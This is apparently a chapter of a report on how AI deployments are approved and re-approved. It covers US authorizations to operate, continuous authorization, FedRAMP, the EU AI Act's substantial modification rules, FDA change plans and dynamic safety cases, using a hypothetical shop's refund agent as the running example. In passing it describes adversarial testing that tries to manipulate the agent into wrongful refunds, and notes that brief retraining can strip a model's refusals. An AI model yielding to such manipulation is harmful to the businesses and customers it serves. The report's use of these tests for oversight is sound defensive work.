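Before the official signs, the team responsible for the system defines its boundary, rates the sensitivity of its information and chooses its safeguards, called *controls*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls, and most military systems need several hundred. Assessors, who may be outside contractors, then check the controls, but only a government official may accept the risk.

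Carroll (2026) explains in *Outpaced*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that an authorization to operate (ATO) covers people, processes and technology together, for one mission. If another unit wants the same software for a different mission, it needs its own ATO. An ATO is therefore much closer to a safety envelope than a product certificate is. Under such a rule, the shop's finance department couldn't use the approved support agent to pay suppliers without a new ATO, even if the agent's prompt stayed the same.

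A team that builds on a platform the government has already authorized can also inherit the platform's controls, such as firewalls and login systems. These can make up more than 80 per cent of the controls the team needs. But the team often has to copy the platform's assessment into its own file by hand, and the copy doesn't change when assessors re-examine the platform. The system then depends on a shared service whose current condition isn't recorded in the system's file, much as OpenAI's sandboxes depended on the package service.

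### Why a dated approval goes stale

Carroll looked for official figures on how long an ATO takes and found none. A cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects found timelines of up to 36 months, and more than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to an online portal. Costs are also hard to determine. Some agencies told the Government Accountability Office that they wanted new cloud services but would not sponsor the authorizations, partly because they would have to hire staff or contractors. In an extreme case of delay, described by a defence official in GovCIO Media's *DOD Expands DevSecOps to Accelerate Software Deployment*, engineers can change the F-35 fighter's software in an hour or two, but the change goes into production two years later. The official doesn't say how much of that time the ATO takes.

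An authorization to operate (ATO) can last up to three years, but the evidence behind it may be out of date before an official signs the authorization. The file describes the system on the day engineers compiled it, and the system may change while the file waits for review.

After a system is authorized, a significant change may need another review, but the rules don't define "significant" precisely. The system's manager can release an update and hope nobody objects, but then the system drifts from what was approved. Waiting for a review can take months, during which users run insecure software with known faults. Agencies have been formally required to monitor systems continuously since 2014, but according to Carroll they rarely do, and officials usually don't review a system again until its ATO expires.

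### Continuous authorization in the Defense Department

In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained a different kind of approval. It covered the process by which the unit built and tested software, so developers could release updates without a new authorization for each one. The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022) opened this route to the whole department. A programme has to demonstrate three competencies:

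- **Continuous monitoring.** The programme monitors all its controls, as close to real time as feasible, and shows the results on a dashboard that the authorizing official can see.
- **Active cyber defence.** Staff can respond to an attack in real or near real time. Scanning for weaknesses and installing patches is not enough.
- **A secure software supply chain.** The programme follows an approved design for *DevSecOps*, a way of working in which developers, security staff and operators share one automated process for building, testing and releasing software.

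Under the Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*, software scans new code, lists its components, raises alerts when a measurement crosses an approved threshold, and closes "control gates" to stop a release. The applicant must show each gate working or supply screenshots of its output. Engineers must define servers and settings in files, expressly to prevent the environment from drifting. An outside team must attack the development and live environments at least once a year.

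People still make the decisions about risk. A programme can apply only if it already has an ordinary ATO with no serious open findings. Its authorizing official and its service's security chief take the evidence to the department's chief information security officer, who grants the continuous authorization. In the U.S. Army (2024) version, the Army's chief information officer grants it. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, a practitioners' guide, suggests a quarterly meeting after authorization, at which the authorizing official reviews new applications and test results and formally accepts the risk again or refuses to.

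Under the 2022 memo, a continuous authorization has no expiry date and lasts as long as the system maintains the required level of security. Under the criteria, an alert goes to the security team, which investigates. If the problem is outside the agreed thresholds, the team may start a review, and the chief information security officer may then revoke the authorization. Poor results from monitoring or an outside test, a security incident caused by carelessness, or a drop in the department's tolerance for risk can all be grounds for revocation. None of them ends the authorization automatically, whereas Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically.

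Revocation may not shut the system down either, because the system can return to its original ATO if the previous authorizing official approves. The team can then no longer release updates continuously, but users keep the software they have. This is a sensible penalty for a careless release process, but it does not address a fault in software that is already running.

### Approving the factory along with the product

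The Defense Department calls an organisation that builds software in this way a *software factory*. The continuous authorization covers the factory's platform and the software it produces, and assessors examine the staff's training as well as the tools. The reasoning is that a good process catches most bad changes, so an official needn't inspect each change.

This is fairly convincing for ordinary code. An engineer can read a change, a scanner can detect known weaknesses in it, and a test of a function usually gives the same result each time. But a model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can determine it by reading the weights. A new version could pass every scan in the software factory and still be easier to persuade to issue an unwarranted refund. cloud.mil's *CI/CD Pipeline* says that AI and machine-learning software needs a different pipeline from web applications, but the criteria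 don't explain what such a pipeline should test.

The shop could add its own behavioural test before every release. Suppose a program makes 400 attempts to talk the agent into a wrongful refund, and blocks the release if five or more succeed. If the agent is unchanged and the approved rate is two in 400, the test would still block about one release in 20 by chance, or two or three a year with weekly releases. A version twice as easy to fool, with an expected four successes, would pass about 63 per cent of the time. More attempts would make the test more reliable.

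Factory approval also assumes that the factory makes the system's important parts. The shop buys its model, so an unannounced change by the supplier would bypass the shop's pipeline. A continuous authorization could suit the shop's prompt, tools, permissions and gateway rules quite well, but for the model, the shop needs separate approval of each version and tests of the live endpoint.

### What the newer rules say about AI

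In September 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, announced a replacement for its risk framework. The department promises a "constant ATO posture" through five phases, from design to operations, and ten principles that include automation and continuous monitoring. The announcement doesn't mention AI models, prompts or agents' permissions. The older criteria for continuous authorization don't name them either, but they do require a diagram of data flows and outside connections and a tool that manages access rights in the cloud. Those requirements would cover parts of the shop's conditions 2 to 5 if the assessors included the agent.

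A Pentagon instruction on software, in effect since 8 September 2026, is more specific. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. This record covers the AI used in development, which may differ from the AI in the finished product. For AI-enabled products, the department's units must check performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring them in operation. Each unit determines the risks and requirements for its own use. On prompts, Harper reports a concern that suppliers might train models on them and an expectation that developers know how to write them, but no rule that treats an edited system prompt as a change to an approved system.

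The Army is meanwhile trying to shorten the wait. Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026, lets companies submit code to the Army's platform for automatic security tests before they have a contract. The Army plans to add frontier AI models to help with the testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). The project's chief architect says the aim is not to loosen security requirements. A "green check mark" means that a company's code has passed the tests, but an ATO also depends on the mission and the people.

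#### FedRAMP and changes to cloud services

Civilian agencies buy much of their software as cloud services, and the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets them share one security assessment of each service. Its newer version, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the paperwork with evidence that software can read and check. It covers only unclassified services.

FedRAMP has also changed what a provider must do before altering an approved service. Providers used to give 30 days' notice of every significant change, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains, and now they owe it only for the largest. The steps in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sort changes as follows:

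| Type of change | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Makes the change; an earlier version of the rules advised against formal notices |
| Adaptive, which adjusts existing parts of the service | Notifies customers afterwards, within ten business days in the earlier version |
| Transformative, which adds, replaces or removes major parts | Gives notice 30 days ahead |
| Change of certification class | Gets a new assessment |

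The details of the earlier version come from FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, and the descriptions of adaptive and transformative changes come from Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards*. Providers must keep auditable records. FedRAMP explains in *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) that it wants agencies to get new capabilities without undue delay, but insists that providers still need strict change management.

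None of these steps mentions models or prompts. A change is significant if it is "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system", and the provider makes that judgement. Suppose an agency uses a support agent like the shop's as a cloud service, and the provider replaces the model. If the provider sees the new model as a better version of an existing part, it will call the change adaptive, and the agency may find out two weeks after citizens have started using it. If the provider calls the change transformative, the agency has 30 days to repeat its fraud tests before the new model is introduced. Both classifications are defensible, but the provider has a commercial reason to prefer adaptive. The agency could require in its contract that every model replacement be classified as transformative.

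#### Federal monitoring

In May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced its 2021 rules on what agencies must log. The new memo, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), sets two priorities, which are to monitor events continuously and to investigate and respond to attacks. Agencies must submit new logging plans for both, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). The memo excludes Defense Department and intelligence systems.

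According to PubKGroup's *Pentagon touts $80M in DOGE cuts but public receipts don't add up*, the logs must capture users' identities, privilege changes and modifications to infrastructure, and must stay searchable for six months. Such a log would record an administrator adding "billing corrections" to an agent's role. It would record a new model version or an edited prompt only if somebody classed it as a modification to infrastructure. Even when a privilege change is logged, a person or a program still has to compare it with what the official approved.

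The Defense Department's continuous authorization criteria for evaluating log events cite the 2021 memo that the White House withdrew, so approval rules can also depend on something that another office changes.

### Carroll's case against the process, and the case for it

Carroll mainly criticizes the process for often producing "compliance theater", complete checklists that reveal little about the actual risk. Officials may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a few staff. Because they can't know every technology, they tend to trust a file that looks familiar. Few assessors understand AI, and some of the documents they request make no sense for a model. Officials get the blame if a system they approved later leaks data, but face no penalty for delaying a useful one. Some programmes therefore look for an official who asks for less.

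The paper quotes a former intelligence officer who "firmly believed" that civilians had died because software repairs were waiting for an ATO, but this is one person's belief about one case. Most of Carroll's other evidence is also qualitative, and the paper illustrates its argument with an invented drone programme. Its account of the incentives is still persuasive because it explains why a decade of reforms has changed so little. Continuous authorization, for instance, speeds up updates for programmes that already have an ATO but doesn't make the first ATO easier to get.

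There are serious arguments for the process, some of them Carroll's. The department keeps security officials separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, so that managers can't override a security concern to meet a deadline. The ATO is often the security official's only means of making a vendor fix anything. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, once proposed skipping all checks before authorization. Carroll rejects this because a fine can't undo the harm if an unassessed system exposes sensitive data.

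Carroll would keep a small published set of critical controls and replace the rest of the checklist with AI systems that continuously attack the software. This resembles OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face intrusion, and it too depends on how capable the attacking models are. Congress has instead passed a law for fiscal year 2026 that sets deadlines for ATO decisions and requires officials to justify delays in writing. This corrects the bias towards delay, but it could push an overworked official to approve a system that deserved further review.

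### ARC-2: authorization tied to distance from a baseline

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, carry continuous authorization over to AI, specifically to robots in places such as warehouses and hospitals. They treat the baseline B as a region that contains every state the certifiers accepted. If S(t) is the state of the system at time t, its departure from the baseline is

Δ(t) = the distance from S(t) to the nearest point in B

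This is zero while the system stays inside the region. Eide and Holt concede that nobody can calculate Δ as a single number, so each authorization has to specify which measurements stand in for it. They group these under four dimensions:

- **Model:** whether the model's version and safety-relevant behaviour have changed.
- **Cognitive:** whether abilities such as noticing people or correcting mistakes have declined since certification.
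- **Operational:** how well the robot performs its tasks and handles unusual cases.
- **Environmental:** whether the surroundings still resemble those of the certification tests.

Large departures on the first three lead to limits on what the robot may do, then suspension of its authorization, and finally revocation. A gradual change in the environment leads to a new certification or a revised operating domain, because the baseline has become a poor standard of comparison. This response to environmental change would sometimes be too lenient for the shop. If a researcher publishes a way to make the model break into databases, the shop should take away the lookup tool before it starts retesting, even though only the agent's environment has changed.

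ARC-2 judges a system by its worst confirmed performance instead of its average. Without the confirmation requirement, false readings would gradually restrict what any robot could do. If a faulty sensor makes one reading in 1,000 falsely terrible, a robot with hourly readings has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one such reading within six weeks, and the bad score would count against it permanently. Eide and Holt therefore set aside a single bad reading until a second one, or a check of where it came from, confirms it.

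They also distinguish withdrawing permission from stopping the robot, since a robot that freezes while lifting a patient could cause the injury that the rules are meant to prevent. The robot should first reach a safe position and hand over to a person. Restrictions can take effect automatically, but only people can widen the robot's authority. A suspended robot can be reinstated through supervised trials and an audit, because operators who expected a suspension to be permanent would have a reason to hide problems.

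The paper reports no experiment or simulation. Whoever issues each authorization would have to set the thresholds, which are the hardest numbers to choose, and Eide and Holt say they have no operational data to base suggestions on. The robot would keep losing its permissions for no reason if the thresholds were too strict, and would stay approved whatever happened if they were too loose.

### AI Deployment Authorisation: a certificate that expires

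*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes something closer to a licence for a deployment, which it defines as the combination of a model, its data, the actions it can take, the people who oversee it, its technical controls and its intended use. Assessors would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on each of risk, alignment with its purpose, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Every score would have to reach a threshold that depends on the country and the field, so excellent auditability couldn't make up for poor control.

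A deployment that passes gets a digitally signed certificate that lists its permitted scope, any conditions, an expiry date and a fingerprint of the evidence. The issuer can revoke the certificate after a serious incident, if the evidence proves wrong, if the system changes beyond its permitted scope, or if regulators raise the thresholds. Regulators would set those thresholds, and Saparning expects insurers to do much of the enforcement by refusing to cover systems without a certificate.

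As written, the scoring rule would approve dangerous systems and reject safe ones, because the paper defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but requires it to be *above* the threshold. Saparning presumably means a score that rises as the risk falls, but a scheme presented as "machine-executable law" has to state that explicitly. The claims for the fingerprint are also too strong. It reveals whether somebody has edited an audit report since the certificate was issued, but it can't detect results that the auditor invented.

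Saparning maps existing legal duties to the five scores but reports no trial of the scheme. The certificate would be useful even without the scores, because it identifies the deployment it covers and has a public expiry date. But it can't detect changes of scope, so somebody has to test for them and report them to the issuer.

### The support agent's authorization

The shop could combine these ideas without scoring anything by having a named manager outside the product team sign a 90-day authorization for the agent under its six conditions and accept an expected loss of up to 50 cents per attempted fraud. Working outside that team protects the manager from pressure to meet sales targets. The shop could also require a written reason for any decision that takes longer than two working days, to avoid the delays that Carroll describes.

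The gateway can automatically restrict the agent by either holding refunds for staff approval or limiting it to answering questions from the help articles. The restriction has to suit the condition in doubt, since holding refunds does nothing about a possible leak of addresses.

| Event | Effect on the authorization | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway refuses 12 or more calls in a day | Narrows: staff approve all refunds | A reviewer finds the cause |
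| The product-review feed joins the agent's sources | Narrows: staff approve refunds in any session that retrieves a review | The shop removes the feed or the manager approves it |
| A test suggests that the supplier has changed the model | Narrows: help articles only | The new model passes the safety tests and the manager signs |
| The hourly network test has not reported for three hours | Narrows: help articles only | The test runs again and passes |
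| A test message gets out, or the agent's endpoint answers without a login | Suspends | Engineers close the path, the test passes and the manager signs |
| One customer receives another's details | Suspends | Engineers find and repair the cause, and the manager signs |
| The supplier retires the approved model | Ends | A new authorization |
| New fraud tests put the expected loss above the accepted limit | Ends | A new authorization |
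| Ninety days pass without a renewal | Ends | A new authorization based on current evidence |

The row about the silent network test matters because when an authorization depends on current evidence, missing evidence has to count as a problem. Otherwise, a broken monitor will keep the agent approved indefinitely.

The number in the first row determines how often false alarms occur. If the gateway normally refuses five calls a day and the refusals are independent, it will refuse 12 or more by chance about twice a year. With a threshold of ten, false alarms would occur about 12 times a year. ARC-2 recommends pairing unreliable alarms with responses that aren't very disruptive, and holding refunds for an afternoon meets that standard. Suspension is much more disruptive to the shop, so the table reserves it for events that are unlikely to be false alarms. The manager should set these numbers,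 because a product team with control over them would be under pressure to change them before every busy season.

Once a suspension takes effect, the gateway refuses every tool call. Customers may be halfway through a conversation, and the agent will have promised some of them refunds that it has not yet issued. The shop's software should pass those conversations to the staff, along with a record of the completed tool calls, so that the staff don't issue the same refund twice.

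## Rules that say which changes need a new approval: the EU AI Act and US medical device law

The shop's manager could list in advance the events that would suspend one support agent, but legislators have to write such a list for thousands of products they have never seen. Companies will put off repairs if every change needs a new approval, as happens in US agencies waiting for an authorization to operate, but if too few changes need one, approvals will cover systems that nobody has tested. Both EU and US rules consider whether the company planned the change before the first approval, but they differ in how exactly the company has to describe it.

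### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its strictest rules to *high-risk* systems. These include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for purposes listed in Annex III, in areas such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. The *provider* is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

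Under *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a change after release is a *substantial modification* if it is

unplanned and (affects compliance or alters the intended purpose)

A change is "unplanned" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment. Only unplanned changes that have one of the two effects count, so even a large planned change does not count.

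*Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same deployer keeps using the system. For systems that keep learning after release, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a recruitment tool could keep adjusting its rankings to recruiters' feedback within the limits its provider had documented.

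For every area in Annex III except biometrics, the provider carries out the new assessment itself, so the same company decides whether a change is substantial and, if it is, whether the changed system passes. National authorities can enforce the rules afterwards, but they first have to learn of the change.

The Act's wording is also ambiguous. The definition covers a change if compliance "is affected", whereas Recital 128, part of the explanatory text before the articles, covers any change that "may affect" it and gives a new operating system as an example. An engineer who replaces the operating system needs a new assessment straight away under the recital's wording, but under the definition could test the system first and conclude that nothing relevant has changed.

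In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant design change as equivalent to a substantial modification. The exemption gives the owner of an old recruitment tool a reason not to improve it, because the first significant design change brings in all the duties at once.

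*Article 96* requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification. They were still in preparation in June 2026, according to the Brussels think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the most detailed analysis of the question so far. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, and all three would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification.

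### A recruitment tool that changes hands

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that judges candidates' videos. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification, because they change both the system's purpose and its risks.

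The answer is much less clear when the retailer makes only one small change. It might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score a candidate needs to be shortlisted. Lowering the score requires no new code or data, only a change to a setting the vendor provides, but it can change who gets an interview. The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version. CERRE does not classify these cases because the answer depends on what the first assessment anticipated and on guidance the Commission has not yet written.

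If a retailer makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider under *Article 25*, and the vendor stops being the provider of that system. The retailer must then do the new assessment, even though it did not write the software. The vendor must help, and since the 2026 amendments this explicitly includes handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The amendments also allow fines for vendors that don't cooperate. A vendor whose system was not high-risk can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn it into a high-risk one.

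CERRE finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the vendor about the change. The vendor might keep sending updates it has tested only on the original version. Vendors that offer a general-purpose system to many customers through an API may have no practical way to find out what those customers have done with it.

The responsibility can also pass to a company that changes only a system's purpose. A business that builds a tool on a general-purpose chatbot to filter job applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE is less sure about a personnel officer who uses the company chatbot to summarise CVs and then ranks the candidates by hand. An agent could also end up performing a high-risk task as one step of a larger job, without anyone deciding to use it for that. The Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, cover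 agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, but they do not settle who is responsible.

#### A change in one system that affects another

CERRE also describes a hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarms, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients so that nurses get fewer false alarms. The vendor of the first system then recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This update is probably not a substantial modification, because the vendor had planned and documented it.

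The ward system now gets scores on a different scale from the one its vendor tested. A score that used to mean "low risk" may now belong to a sicker patient, whose alarm will then sound too late. Nobody has changed the ward system, so its vendor has no modification to assess. Cloudflare's bot model failed in much the same way, after a permission change elsewhere altered the model's list of features. The AI Act's definition works best when a system's safety depends on its own parts.

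Many small changes cause a similar problem, because each may be too minor to count. CERRE suggests the Commission could require a periodic check on whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it worries about the extra work. The check would be worth having for the same reason the shop should compare every new refund rule with the approved baseline rather than the previous version.

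### Predetermined change control plans for US medical devices

Under the AI Act, providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. A provider could try to cover all future changes in advance by writing that "newer versions may replace the underlying model". US medical device law makes it harder to rely on such broad wording.

The manufacturer of a device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes described in a *predetermined change control plan*. A manufacturer can include this plan in its application and, if the FDA authorises it, later make those changes without applying again.

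In its guidance on such plans for AI software, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks for three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA wants modifications that are specific enough for the manufacturer to test and that keep the device within its intended use.

The FDA had proposed the idea in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device*. One of its invented examples is software for intensive care that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it later so that it gives fewer false alarms. In the format that the FDA now uses, the plan might look like this:

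| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer might write |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms; the inputs and the purpose stay the same |
| Modification protocol | How to collect the data, retrain the model, test it on patients it has not seen and release it; the new version must detect at least as many emergencies as the authorised one |
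| Impact assessment | Nurses may respond faster to fewer alarms, but the average could hide worse results for some patients, so the tests report each group separately |

If the retrained version passes, the manufacturer records the results and releases it, but the plan does not cover a version that fails. In another version of the FDA's example, the retrained software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead. The manufacturer can't advertise this under the plan, because a prediction is a different claim from an alarm and doctors might act on it differently. The FDA has to review the new claim even though the software has improved.

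Comparing each release with the authorised version matters because small declines can add up. If the software originally detects 95 per cent of emergencies and the protocol lets each release fall one percentage point below the previous one, five releases could all pass and leave it detecting only 90 per cent. For ordinary software changes, the FDA likewise tells manufacturers to compare the new device with the one it last cleared.

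Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, was an early device authorised with such a plan. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before Congress passed the exception, and highlighted its use of a change plan in the agency's 2021 action plan for AI software.

These plans suit a manufacturer that trains its own model. The protocol has to cover data, retraining, testing and release, but a company that builds a device on another company's general-purpose model controls only testing and release. It could plan to test each new version from its supplier but could hardly describe in advance how that version will differ. A long list of behavioural tests would help but would cover only the failures the company had thought of.

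### Reports on frontier models

The AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, justifying why the risks are acceptable. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, much as Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do.

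The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computation when the model answers, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before putting the change on the market. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

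Serious incidents and developments that cast doubt on the earlier tests are also triggers. The Code thus covers failures like the shop's condition 6, in which outsiders discover an ability that the model had all along. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification can't cover this, because nobody has changed the system. For high-risk systems, the Act instead relies on *post-market monitoring*, which requires providers to collect information about their systems in use and correct the problems they find.

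A company that retrains somebody else's model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set a rough test for this, with a threshold of one third of the computation used in the original training. Computation is a poor guide to safety, because a short round of training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied how to measure the change in a model's behaviour instead, as part of a broader assessment of whether it counts as a new model.

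California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, they must publish a report that covers, among other things, its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law does not define "substantially modified", so each company chooses its own criteria. Large developers must explain theirs in their published safety frameworks, where outsiders can read them.

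### Four changes to the support agent

The shop's agent needs no new approval under any of these rules, because it isn't a medical device and handling refunds is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The shop only has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate, from the time of the original proposal, that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements.

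The rules are still worth testing on the refund agent, because companies may copy them. For the EU column, suppose refund agents were high-risk and the shop had bought its agent from a vendor. For the US column, suppose a hospital agent recommends drug doses, with a maximum dose in place of the refund limit.

| Change | AI Act | US device rules | Code of Practice and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor installs a new model version | Substantial if unplanned and it affects, say, accuracy | New application, unless the plan covers it and it passes the tests | The model's developer reports on the new model |
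| The shop adds public product reviews | Substantial if unplanned and it makes the agent easier to manipulate; the shop becomes the provider | Review likely if the vendor adds the source, but usually not if the hospital does | Nothing |
| The shop raises the limit from $100 to $500 | Probably not substantial | Review likely if the vendor raises the maximum, but usually not if the hospital uses a setting the vendor supplied | Nothing |
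| The shop's network team opens an outside connection | Substantial if unplanned and it weakens cybersecurity; the shop becomes the provider | Usually nothing if the hospital changes its own network | Nothing |

The new model version gets the most attention, but the developer's reports cover dangers such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they would not show whether fraudsters succeed more often. The vendor has to test for that. Under the AI Act, the vendor could avoid a new assessment if it had planned for new versions in general terms.

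The Code and SB 53 do not cover the other three changes because both bind the model's developer, and the shop makes these changes. A developer might have to update its report if customers in general began to connect its model to private data and open networks, but it is unlikely to hear about one shop doing so.

The AI Act probably doesn't cover the higher limit either. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a shop that loses more of its own money to fraud harms none of them. A leak of customers' addresses could violate their fundamental rights, so failing to assess the review feed and the network connection would be more serious than failing to assess the higher limit.

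The AI Act's definition could cover both changes, but someone has to apply it. The content team thinks it is improving the agent's answers, and the network team thinks it is fixing parcel tracking. Nobody planned for either change, so neither team has written instructions to ask whether the definition applies. Even if each team did ask, it might find its own change harmless, because the worst leak can happen only when both changes are in place.

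The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, defines substantial modification in nearly the same way as the AI Act. According to CERRE, the test in the Commission's draft guidance on that law is whether an update introduces new threat vectors, makes new attacks possible or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. This is a better question for the network team than whether "compliance is affected", because an engineer who knows what the agent reads can answer it more easily.

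The shop could also write its own change plan on the FDA's model and apply it to its staff as well as its vendor. For the refund limit, the manager has accepted an expected loss of 50 cents per attempted fraud. If r is the share of attempts that succeed and L is the limit, the plan could allow any L for which

r × L ≤ $0.50

With a $500 limit, the target is at most one successful attempt in 1,000, but the original tests found five times that rate. To be 95 per cent confident that a repaired agent meets the target, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. The shop may prefer to keep the agent's limit at $100 over Christmas and have staff approve anything larger.

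No such formula exists for network connections, so the plan should require the manager's signature for any connection. The shop's cloud account can block connections by default, as it can block public addresses.

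## Safety cases that are revised as the system changes

A change plan shows the shop's staff which changes need a signature, but not which reasons for trusting the agent a change has undermined. If the supplier replaces the model, the results of the testers' 400 fraud attempts no longer apply to the agent, but the proof that no gateway rule allows a refund above $100 still holds. To tell which evidence a change affects, the shop has to record which claims each piece of evidence supports and what that evidence depends on. A safety case that includes these links and is revised whenever one breaks is called a *dynamic safety case*.

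### Tying a claim to a measurement

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the narrower claims that together justify it below, and the evidence at the bottom. At the shop, the main claim "no customer sees another customer's details" could be supported by the narrower claim "the lookup tool returns only the customer's own orders", which is supported by a test.

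UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires companies to attach *safety performance indicators* to the tree of claims in a safety case. Each indicator is a measurement tied to one claim, and if it breaches a set threshold, that counts against the claim. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning behind this requirement in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. They treat a breach as showing that the claim has failed, but a claim can also fail without a breach, because the measurement covers only some of the ways it could be false.

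*Lagging* indicators count harm that has already happened, such as leaked orders, while *leading* indicators detect signs of trouble beforehand, such as a rise in refused calls. Under UL 4600, a safety case can't rely on lagging indicators alone. Lagging indicators would be nearly useless for leaks at the shop anyway, because leaks are so rare.

Denney and Pai add a third part to the indicator, the *exposure*, which is the period or number of operations over which engineers measure it. For their taxiing aircraft, one indicator allows at most one runway overrun in a million taxi operations. If overruns occurred at exactly that rate, chance alone would still produce two or more in a million operations about 26 per cent of the time. A breach of this kind of indicator is therefore a reason to investigate before rewriting the safety case. By contrast, a single test message that gets out of a closed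 network is enough to refute the claim.

Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. One would trigger when a loss occurs even though nothing lower in the tree has breached its threshold. If a customer of the shop received a stranger's address while every measurement was within its limits, the shop would know that its tree lacked a claim or that a threshold was too loose. Ratiu and colleagues call this initial work and list ways it could fail, such as a warning that arrives too late to act on.

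### From driverless cars to AI models

Denney and Pai say the idea of linking monitoring to revisions of the safety argument comes from their earlier work on dynamic safety cases. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) applies this idea to the most capable general-purpose models. It combines safety performance indicators with *checkable safety arguments*, a method from the car industry in which the argument is written in a form that software can compare with the current system.

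Links and indicators catch different problems. If the claim "the refund limit is $100" is linked to the gateway's rules, software can find a contradiction between them before a customer makes a request. Indicators cover what the configuration files don't show, such as whether a message can leave the network.

If the hourly test message reaches an outside address, the software marks the claim "the agent has no outbound access" as unsupported, along with every claim further up the tree that depends on it. Staff can see that the argument about leaks has lost some of its support, while the argument about refund losses is unaffected. They can close the path and repeat the test, restrict the agent, or build a new argument that doesn't need a closed network. Cârlan and colleagues call the process semi-automated because people still decide how to respond.

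Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template safety case about hacking, in which a developer argues that a model would give attackers little help. This shows that the bookkeeping works, but not that a company under commercial pressure would withdraw a claim when the software flagged it. They also acknowledge that the first version of the argument may be wrong. If it is, the system would be maintaining a flawed argument.

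### Software that recalculates the argument

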